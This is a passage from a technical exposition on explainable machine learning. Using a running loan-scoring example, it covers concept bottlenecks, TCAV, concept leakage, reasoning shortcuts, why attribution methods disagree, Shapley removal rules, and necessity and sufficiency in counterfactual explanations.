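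A user can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Suppose g extracts the three loan features from scanned documents and f is the loan formula. If g wrongly output a short history for an applicant with a high income and a missed payment, a clerk could correct it, and the score would rise from 20 to 70. For the X-rays, replacing two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results are better than real use would give, because all birds of a species had the same concept labels and Koh and colleagues assumed that experts make no mistakes. These corrections show how the model responds to a concept, but not what would happen if a doctor removed a bone spur.

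Correcting the concept values does not always help. One joint model was trained with too little weight on the concepts, and its error rose slightly when it received the true values. Its f had evidently learned to use something other than the concepts' intended meaning.

### Explanation afterwards: concept activation vectors

A concept bottleneck requires concept labels and a new model. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from Kim and colleagues, works on a finished network:

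1. The analyst collects examples of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. Thirty images per concept were enough in one case.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations in one of its layers.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector v at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector.
4. For each image x of a class such as "zebra", the analyst computes how the class score h changes when the activations a(x) move slightly in the direction of v: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
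5. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of images produces a vector, which may be meaningless. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and discards the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

For zebras, "striped" was the most important of the textures tested. The score for "female" was high for the class "apron", which exposed a bias in the network. Kim and colleagues also studied a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, it was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. Because the explanation used her own diagnostic terms, a doctor who saw the scores could object to them, and she said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight.

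The TCAV score measures how often moving in a concept's direction raises the model's output, but not by how much. If we treat the loan features as a layer that accepts intermediate values, we can define "character" as the direction that combines a longer history and fewer missed payments in equal parts. Moving in that direction raises every applicant's score, by 21 points per unit for low incomes and 49 for high ones. Moving towards a higher income also raises every applicant's score. Both concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 1, so we can't tell from their TCAV scores which matters more.

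Koh and colleagues add that a concept may not be recoverable from a trained network. When they used linear classifiers to read the bird attributes from a standard network, the average error was 9%, compared with 3% for a bottleneck. Even an accurate classifier would not show how to change one concept inside the network without changing others.

### Concept leakage

A concept value can be accurate and still carry information that its name does not suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained g to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. They then trained f to predict from those two values whether a digit was odd or even. The true answer to both concepts was always no, so f should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right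 69% of the time.

The explanation is that g returns probabilities. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 0 does, and f can use such small differences to work out which digit it has. This is called concept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it, task leakage, as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one variable reveals about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it and Y is the outcome. A leaky loan model could give high earners a capacity of 0.9 if they had never missed a payment and 0.8 if they had. A reader would see high capacity in both cases, while f subtracted points for the missed payment.

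Leakage tends to be worse when important concepts are missing. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome was positive if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A model given only the true values of those two can reach an AUC (the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one) of at most 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must also have contained information about the third condition. Rounding the values to yes or no reduces leakage, but with many concepts even the rounded values can reveal a lot about the input. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) objects that training a component to predict a concept does not stop it from carrying other information.

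Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With 22 of the 112 bird attributes, a model designed to avoid leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.3%, and its named concepts were almost as accurate (AUC of 93.7% versus 93.9%). Its training penalized errors made when all the named concepts had their true values, which encouraged f to use those concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when training omitted the penalty.

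These results show that leakage does not always make corrections useless, but they are less convincing as a defence of the explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with incomplete concepts cannot fully explain its predictions even without leakage. But a model without leakage bases its prediction only on the named concepts, so a reader can trace even a wrong prediction to them. When a model also uses 500 unnamed values, the reader cannot tell how much of a decision came from those values. A birdwatching app may well accept that in return for 26 points of accuracy, but a lender that must give applicants reasons has less room to.

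### Concepts supplied by language models

Experts rarely have time to label thousands of cases, so developers increasingly use a language model to list relevant concepts and a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to label the cases with those concepts. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the labelling step in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* by giving every method the same expert-written list of concepts. The tasks included predicting the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes in photographs and identifying bird species.

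| Source of concept labels | Celebrities: task, concepts, leakage | Birds: task, concepts, leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.95, 0.75, 0.41 | 0.69, 0.91, 0.10 |
| CLIP (in a model called LF-CBM) | 0.99, 0.41, 0.53 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO (in VLG-CBM) | 0.98, 0.32, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.79, 0.02 |

All scores have a maximum of 1, and lower leakage is better. On the celebrity photographs, the models with machine-made labels predicted the outcome better than the model with human labels, but their concepts were much worse. Debole and colleagues report the concept scores as AUCs, for which guessing normally gives 0.5, so the lowest scores are odd and only the comparison between models seems safe. For birds, Grounding DINO's labels agreed well with the human ones and produced much better concepts than CLIP's. The quality of machine-made concepts depends heavily on the labelling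 model and the subject, and newer models may label better.

Developers normally also let the language model write the list, which can run to thousands of concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that long lists improve accuracy partly because they let more information through, whether or not the concepts are meaningful.

Low leakage alone does not show that an explanation is good. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four architectures trained on discovered concepts. One of them, ECBM, had almost no leakage (0.002, compared with 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck), but only because it predicts the outcome from the image rather than from its concepts.

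### Reasoning shortcuts

Unlike leakage, which adds something to a concept, a reasoning shortcut gives the concept the wrong meaning. Shortcuts arise in neurosymbolic systems, where a neural network recognises concepts and written rules turn them into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a shortcut as a case where the answers are accurate and obey the rules even though the network has learned the concepts incorrectly. Its example is a driving system with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the car still stops every time. More data would not help, even if it covered every combination of concepts, because the correct and faulty networks give the same answers.

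In a standard test, a network sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025, not the paper of the same main title by Ross and colleagues) gives the example of a 3 and a 2, which sum to 5. A network that reads the 3 as a 2 and the 2 as a 3 also gets 5. The paper proposes prototypes as a remedy for such shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules. Adding an example with two 3s would break the symmetry in this case, because the network would answer 4 instead of 6.

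The loan decision is also symmetric. The lender approves applicants who have both a high income and a long history, so a network that swapped the two concepts would still get all eight decisions right. But its explanation for rejecting A, who has a high income, would be that the income was too low. Training on the scores would expose the mistake, because a high income alone gives 40 points and a long history alone gives 30. Without the scores, somebody has to check the concepts directly, and a few labelled cases may be enough for that.

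### A type of explanation or a vocabulary

Most of these methods produce one of the other five types of explanation in different words. The five Cs give attributions for groups of features, and TCAV measures the importance of a concept. Koh and colleagues use their bottleneck for counterfactuals, such as that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had detected a wider joint space. An analyst could also draw partial dependence curves for f, or look for interactions between its concepts. In this respect knowledge infusion changes only the vocabulary, and the explanations keep their usual weaknesses. For example, C's character score of zero results from the same kind of cancellation that makes a Shapley value of zero ambiguous.

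Penalties and monotonic constraints change the model and return no explanation, so they don't fit this description. Causal models for recourse are similar, since they add knowledge about the world to a search for counterfactuals.

The rules of an expert system can provide a justification, which the other five concepts cannot. "Your short history lowered your score by 20 points" describes a model, while "A short history gives a lender little evidence of how you repay" gives a reason that people in the field accept and that an applicant can dispute. But in a learned model, the reason given may not match the calculation. For example, a hospital could have explained an asthma patient's low risk score by saying that such patients receive closer care. That was true of the data, but it would have been dangerous to give these patients less care because of it.

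## Why methods disagree about the same feature

Two methods can contradict each other even when they explain the same prediction in the same terms. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained model predictions at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

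Almost all of them (24) thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The strictest, signed rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position and sign in both.

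They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients (the slopes of the output with respect to each feature):

- For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants.
- For a network that sorted news articles by topic, signed rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
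- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. For applicant A, the narrower LIME fit gave credit history a slope of +42, while its Shapley value was −20. Both methods rank history first, but the slope describes what a longer history would do, while the Shapley value describes what A's short history contributed. Signed rank agreement on the top feature is therefore 0, although both descriptions are true. In the tabular data, plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed well with gradients multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, probably because the first pair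 reports slopes and the second reports contributions.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. The participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. Common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with intuition (32%) and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation that reveals a fault in the model will often look wrong at first.

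Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half relied on personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way of resolving them, and 14% suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people.

### Running a model without a feature

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement between feature-based methods to two choices. One is how much of each interaction a feature receives, which separates pure, partial and full effects. The other is the rule for running the model without a feature. A trained model needs a value for every input, so a method that "removes" a feature has to put something in its place. If S is the set of known features, there are three main rules:

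- Baseline removal fills in fixed values b: F(x_S, b₋S).
- Marginal removal averages over the missing features as they occur in the whole population: E[F(x_S, X₋S)].
- Conditional removal averages only over cases that share the known values: E[F(x_S, X₋S) | X_S = x_S].

Marginal and conditional removal give the same result when the features are independent, as in the original loan table. Suppose instead that every applicant has either both advantages, income and history, or neither. The lender keeps the same formula, but only four kinds of applicant remain, with scores of 20 (applicant C), 0, 90 and 70. Their mean is 45.

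When only C's low income is known, marginal removal still fills in a long history half of the time, so the average score is 15. Under conditional removal, a low income implies a short history, so the average is 10. Revealing income first lowers the average by 30 points under the marginal rule and by 35 under the conditional rule. Revealing it after history lowers the average by 10 and 0 points, respectively. The Shapley value averages the changes from the two orders. The table's baseline rule uses the approved applicant without a missed payment.

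| Removal rule | Income | History | Missed payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −40 | −30 | 0 | −70 |
| Marginal | −20 | −15 | +10 | −25 |
| Conditional | −17.5 | −17.5 | +10 | −25 |

The baseline values sum to −70 because they compare C with somebody who scored 90, and not with the mean.

The partial dependence on income still runs from 15 to 55, but half of the scores it averages are now for nonexistent applicants with a high income and a short history, or the reverse. The conditional average uses only real applicants and runs from 10 to 80, but part of that rise is due to history.

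### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal removal with a causal argument in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Income and history may be linked in the world, but an analyst can change one entry without changing the other. The effect of setting an entry is therefore the average output with the other entries drawn from their usual distribution, which is what marginal removal computes. Calculating this average requires no knowledge of how the real features affect each other.

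Critics object that conditional removal can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a second lender uses the formula 20 + 70I − 20D, which has no term for history but gives all four applicants the same scores as before. Marginal removal gives applicant C −35 for income and 0 for history, which matches the formula. Conditional removal gives −17.5 to each, as it did for the first lender, because it runs the model only on the real applicants, whose scores haven't changed.

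Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that marginal averages were the correct definition, and that attempts to approximate conditional averages more closely were therefore a mistake.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) argues that v(S) should be the best estimate of the prediction for someone who knows only the features in S. Someone who knows that C has a low income, and that low incomes go with short histories, would not imagine C with a long history. Marginal removal also relies on the model's output for combinations of feature values that may never occur.

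Conditional averages are harder to compute, because the analyst has to estimate how the missing features depend on every set of known ones. Aas and colleagues recommend combining two methods. They weight the training cases by their similarity to the case being explained when up to three features are known, and assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution when more are known. In a simulation with ten skewed features, the combination reduced the mean absolute error from 1.18 for ordinary Kernel SHAP to 0.20.

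They also explained a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 summaries of customers' bank transactions. They sorted the features into 12 correlated groups and added up the Shapley values in each. For one customer, one group raised the predicted risk the most under conditional removal but lowered it the most under marginal removal. Grouping can remove the disagreement in simpler cases. If an analyst reports income and history together, C gets −35 under both rules. But grouping only works this well if the groups are independent of each other and do not interact.

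Each side's experiments use the Shapley value that side favors as the correct answer. Aas and colleagues measured error against exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the truth, which is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. These experiments can show how well a method estimates the chosen value, but not which value is right.

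In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. They trained a model of loan defaults on data from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten features to their averages in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This result was guaranteed, because marginal values in a linear model measure exactly this change. It still illustrates why a refused applicant should prefer marginal values, since conditional values can give credit to an input that the model ignores, and changing that input would not affect the prediction.

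In their other example, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because the credit spread to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. A biologist looking for genes to test wants these candidates even if the model didn't use them. An elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

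Whether it is a fault to assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use also depends on the explanation's purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality without body-mass index, but conditional removal still assigned the index some importance because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this to find stand-ins for a protected characteristic that the developer had excluded, although checking the correlations directly would be simpler.

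*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) accepts that the purpose matters, preferring marginal values in court and conditional values in a hospital, but argues that conditional values are true to both the model and the data. It splits each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes through dependent features. Reporting the parts separately helps, because readers can then see that history affects the second lender's score only through its link with income. But the total alone does not describe the model, since the two lenders' different models give identical totals.

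### Extrapolation

Marginal removal has a practical problem even when the question is about the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated 2,000 cases with ten features between 0 and 1 and the outcome

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

The first five features have equal coefficients, so they should tie for importance. When all features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a random forest, a neural network and a linear model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear model still ranked all the features correctly.

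Hooker and Mentch attribute the errors to extrapolation. Shuffling x₁ pairs high values of x₁ with low values of x₂, a combination almost absent from the training data. A linear model extends its straight line into this empty region, which is correct in this case. A random forest can only average the outcomes of training cases, which may be far away. In a simpler test where the outcome depended on x₁ alone, different trees based their predictions for the empty corners on cases from opposite ends of the data. The forest's predictions there changed with x₂, so x₂ looked important. Neural networks trained on similar data gave widely varying predictions in the same corners. Partial dependence and ICE curves also use such combinations. If a model includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

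Hooker and Mentch suggest several remedies for importance scores:

- Draw new values of the feature from its distribution given the other features.
- Drop the feature, train a new model and measure the loss of accuracy.
- Shuffle the feature (or redraw it as in the first remedy), then train a new model on the altered data.

These methods produced similar feature rankings in a simulation. In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high by a random forest's standard permutation measure but low when the forest was retrained after shuffling. For effect curves, the suggested remedies are to mark which part of each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve lies within the data, or to fit a simpler additive model.

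The remedies take more computation and measure a different quantity, namely what a feature adds to the others. This is why the importance scores of x₁ and x₂ fell as their correlation rose. In the loan variant, income and history supply the same information, so dropping either one and retraining loses nothing, and both get an importance of zero. But dropping them together loses 1,225 of the 1,325 points of variance in the loan scores. Hooker and Mentch therefore advise removing correlated features jointly as well as one at a time.

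### Regions where methods agree

GRANITE avoids choosing between methods by looking for parts of the data where the choice makes little difference. Herbinger and colleagues illustrate it with the model

F = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ follows a normal distribution around 0, X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and X₄ follows a normal distribution centred on X₃. The full effect of X₁ is 3x₁x₂, but its pure effect is zero because its slope is +3 in half of the cases and −3 in the other half, and these cancel out. If the analyst splits the cases by X₂, both effects become 3x₁ when X₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when X₂ is −1.

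The removal rules give different effects for X₄. Under marginal removal, the effect is 2x₄. Conditional removal adds the expected value of X₃ given x₄, because x₄ carries information about X₃. For x₄ = 1, the effect is 2 under marginal removal and about 2.76 under conditional removal. Splitting the data by X₃ removes the difference, because X₃ is then constant within each half.

GRANITE searches for such splits much as REPID does, but it minimises the disagreement between any two chosen explanations, so it can also deal with removal rules. On the bicycle data, Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the original disagreement remained on test cases for an ensemble of boosted trees:

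| Explanations compared | Source of disagreement | Two regions | Up to eight regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence curves | Interactions | 30% | 4% |
| Full and pure importance for accuracy | Interactions | 42% | 6% |
| Conditional average and partial dependence | Removal rule | 36% | 11% |
| Conditional and ordinary permutation importance | Removal rule | 26% | 3% |

The regions themselves can be informative. Splitting by working day showed that rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that a single average curve blurs. However, smooth effects may need many regions. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of cases, so Herbinger and colleagues used a sample of 1,000.

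Removing the comparison a person needs can also make methods agree. In the loan variant, splitting by income makes the two removal rules agree completely. C's region then contains only low-income applicants with short histories, whose mean score is 10. Income and history both get a value of 0, and the only remaining contribution is +10 for having no missed payment. Every method would give this explanation, but it does not explain why the lender refused C.

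*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different methods agree about it, with a setting for how much agreement to demand. This may be useful if it produces a simpler model, but methods can also agree on something misleading. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) instead shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP, LIME and the rules of a random forest side by side, so that experts can check conflicts against what they know. Three specialists found the tool useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in XAI had trouble relating the rules to the scores.

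### Equally accurate models

The same method can also give different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes) on 24 datasets, then compared SHAP rankings between pairs of models on cases that all five classified the same way. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom boosted trees and the logistic regression both rated as high-risk, the trees gave most weight to prior convictions and the regression to age.

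These figures probably overstate the effect of the model alone. The study used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, so the method changed along with the model. The logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, at 79% against 82–83%, and two models that both predict "high risk" may give quite different probabilities. As a control, Thackshanaramana retrained boosted trees with different random seeds and found a correlation of exactly 1.000. But the software's default settings involve no random sampling, so the retrained models were probably identical.

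*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared neural networks that performed about equally well and found that their explanations differed most when training started from different random weights. The order of the training data and random dropout of units had less effect.

This lets developers choose the explanation they want. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls the risk "explanation hackability". It finds the feature that most often ranks in the top k across near-optimal models, then measures the share of those models that rank it outside their top k. In the loan variant, a third formula, 20 + 70H − 20D, also gives all four applicants their usual scores. A lender that would rather blame C's history than C's income can adopt this formula without changing any decision, and marginal removal will then correctly give −35 for history and 0 for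 income.

### Settling a disagreement

Scoring each explanation against a supposed right answer, as some practitioners suggested, does not resolve conflicts between models. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that with a fixed answer, the same explanation scores highest for every model, even if the models weigh the features differently. If the fixed answer were that income and history matter equally, attributing −17.5 to each would score highest for all three loan formulas, two of which ignore one of the features.

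When methods disagree because they use different removal rules, more data or computing won't resolve the conflict, so the analyst has to ask a more exact question. C needs marginal values to learn how the lender's program treated the file, while someone estimating C's score from income alone needs conditional values. When extrapolation causes the disagreement, an analyst can partly resolve it by checking how many of the altered inputs resemble real cases, and can retrain the model if most do not.

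When equally accurate models disagree, C needs an explanation only of the model that the lender used. The other models do not make that explanation false, but they give C grounds to ask why the lender chose this one. A researcher studying what predicts repayment has no reason to favour any one of these models. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), which deals with equally accurate models that pick out different genes, notes that earlier work supports reporting importance as a range over all good models, as Fisher and colleagues did for COMPAS.

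New cases can narrow that range if they break the correlation. An applicant with a low income, a long history and no missed payment would score 30 under the first formula, 20 under the second and 90 under the third. How such applicants repay would show which formula comes closest. No explanation method can determine this from the four kinds of applicant in the data.

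## Whether importance scores and counterfactuals answer the same question

In the original loan table, applicant A's missed payment has a Shapley value of −10, yet clearing it would not change the lender's decision. Part of this discrepancy arises because the Shapley value explains the score, while A asked about the decision. The missed payment's Shapley value for the decision is 0, so it is irrelevant under both the attribution and the counterfactual.

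Importance scores and counterfactuals still give different answers about income. Applicant A's high income gets a positive value, although the lender would also refuse A with a low income. Applicant C gets −0.125 for a low income and −0.125 for a short history, which look like two separate faults. Fixing only one would not change the decision, so C's counterfactual has to change both.

### Necessity and sufficiency

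Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, trace the remaining disagreement to two meanings of "cause". They borrow from the theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of one particular event:

necessity = Pr(the decision changes, if only this feature changes)

sufficiency = Pr(the decision stays the same, if this feature is fixed and the others vary)

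For the loan decisions, we can let the other features vary over the eight applicants.

| Feature value | Necessity | Sufficiency | Shapley value for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high income | 0 | 1/2 | +1/8 |
| A: short history | 1 | 1 | −3/8 |
| A: missed payment | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |
| C: low income | 0 | 1 | −1/8 |
| C: short history | 0 | 1 | −1/8 |
| C: no missed payment | 0 | 3/4 | 0 |

The lender refuses three quarters of all applicants, so a sufficiency of 3/4 means the feature makes no difference. C's low income is sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because C's short history would lead to refusal anyway. A looser definition of cause also includes features that would affect the decision for some other values of the remaining features. C's low income is a cause in this sense, because it would determine the decision if C had a long history.

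Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP tend to favour sufficient ones. The table mostly supports this, but a Shapley value combines the two. Revealing A's short history first lowers the expected approval rate from 1/4 to 0, which reflects sufficiency. Revealing it last lowers the rate from 1/2 to 0, which reflects necessity, because half of the possible histories would have led to approval. The Shapley value of −3/8 is the average of these two changes. For C's low income, the changes are −1/4 and 0, so the whole value comes from sufficiency.

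*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends both ideas to scores. A set of features is sufficient if knowing only those features gives an average output close to the prediction. It is necessary if knowing only the other features gives an average output close to the overall mean. Applicants with a short history average 20, the same as A's score, so A's history is sufficient. A's income and history, without the missed payment, give an average of 30. The overall mean is 35, so the missed payment is necessary if the analyst tolerates a gap of 5 points.

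The two sets have no feature in common. The paper proves that they must overlap if the tolerance is less than half the distance between the prediction and the mean (7.5 points here) and at least one of the sets keeps its property whenever features are added to it. Neither set does here. Adding income to history, for example, moves the average from 20 to 30. The paper therefore recommends looking for one small set that does well on a weighted combination of both criteria.

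### Tests on credit data and hospital admissions

Mothilal and colleagues used counterfactuals to test the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest. To test whether a feature was necessary, they searched for counterfactuals that changed only that feature. To test whether it was sufficient, they fixed it and searched for counterfactuals that changed any of the others. They ran both tests on 200 cases from each of the Adult-Income, LendingClub and German-Credit datasets.

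On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing a single top-three feature produced a valid counterfactual less than half the time, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time. A top feature's value was also not sufficient to preserve the prediction, since on Adult-Income and German-Credit the search for counterfactuals succeeded about as often with that feature fixed as with no restriction.

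LendingClub was a partial exception because one feature, the loan grade the company assigns, dominates the dataset. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the researchers asked for one counterfactual, changing the grade alone nearly always produced it, but the grade's sufficiency was still below 20%.

These tests are hard to pass. On German-Credit, the necessity test compares one feature with all 17 outside the top three, and a single feature out of 20 rarely guarantees a decision by itself. Still, the results show that a reader should not treat a list of top features as a list of things to change.

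Counting how often each feature changes across counterfactuals also gives an importance ranking. In 98% of the German-Credit cases, DiCE's two most important features were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. DiCE is designed to find varied counterfactuals, which favours such features. A method without this preference agreed better with LIME and SHAP.

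The differences were larger for a neural network that predicted hospital admission from 222 features. Thirteen came from triage, nine were demographic, and 200 recorded whether the patient had a particular complaint. DiCE ranked the triage features highest, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic features. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated. An auditor who used only LIME might conclude that the model hardly relied on demographics, while one who used either SHAP or DiCE would have reason to question its fairness.

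LIME's ranking was also a poor guide to necessity. Its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, this feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse, which DiCE often ranked among its top ten.

### Sufficient and contrastive reasons in logic

Formal logic definitions use guarantees instead of probabilities. An abductive explanation, or sufficient reason, is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision. A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the decision while all other features stay fixed. Both sets must be minimal, so no feature can be left out.

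| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A (refused) | {history} | {history} |
| C (refused) | {income}, {history} | {income, history} |
| Both approved applicants | {income, history} | {income}, {history} |

Each column determines the other. A hitting set shares at least one feature with every set in a list. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. C's only contrastive explanation is {income, history}, so its two sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets {income} and {history}.

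The proof has two parts. If a set of features has none in common with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation can still change the decision while the set stays fixed, so the set isn't sufficient. If the set shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, any change of decision would have to alter a fixed feature, so fixing the set guarantees the decision.

The complete lists of "why" and "why not" answers therefore contain the same information about which features matter, but a single item from either list does not. If C learns only that a low income is sufficient for refusal, C may conclude that a better-paid job would bring approval. The missed payment appears in neither column, because a feature that is not part of any sufficient reason cannot be part of a contrastive explanation.

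A contrastive explanation promises only that some change to those features works, and an ordinary counterfactual covers only one input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, add a guarantee for a whole range of inputs. Their counterfactuals specify which features to change, which to keep, and which are free to take any value. The algorithm has three steps:

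1. Find a contrastive explanation and an input in which changing those features changes the decision.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the new decision that includes all of the changed features. They prove that one always exists.
3. Tell the person to keep the other features in that sufficient reason as they are.

For A, the first step changes the history to a long one. The sufficient reason for approval is then {income, history}, so A has to keep the high income, but the missed payment makes no difference. This is more useful than the counterfactual alone, because A now knows not to build a history in a way that reduces income. C has nothing to keep, because both features in the sufficient reason have to change.

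Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using ensembles of decision trees and small neural networks.

| | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per explanation | 2.1 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Changed no more features than DiCE | 87% | 80% |
| Average share of features left free | 58% | 22% |
| Average number of features to keep | 8 | 19 |

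The median explanation changed only one feature, but it is hard to follow an instruction to keep 19 others constant. The networks had just two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, and the method needs a solver that can analyze the whole model. The guarantee also covers only the current model.

### What attributions can reveal about what-if questions

The experiments by Mothilal and colleagues leave open whether a better attribution method could answer what-if questions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of methods cannot do so reliably. The family includes every method with two properties:

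- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average output over the background, as in the efficiency axiom.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP, in the version with marginal removal, has both properties. So does integrated gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and has only the attributions to go by. The user's rule for deciding has a specificity (the worst-case chance of a correct answer when the output rises) and a sensitivity (the same when it falls). The theorem states that

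specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss scores 1, and a perfect rule would score 2. The result holds for any two behaviours near the input, including "the output changes" and "the output does not change". It assumes that the feature is continuous and that part of the background lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

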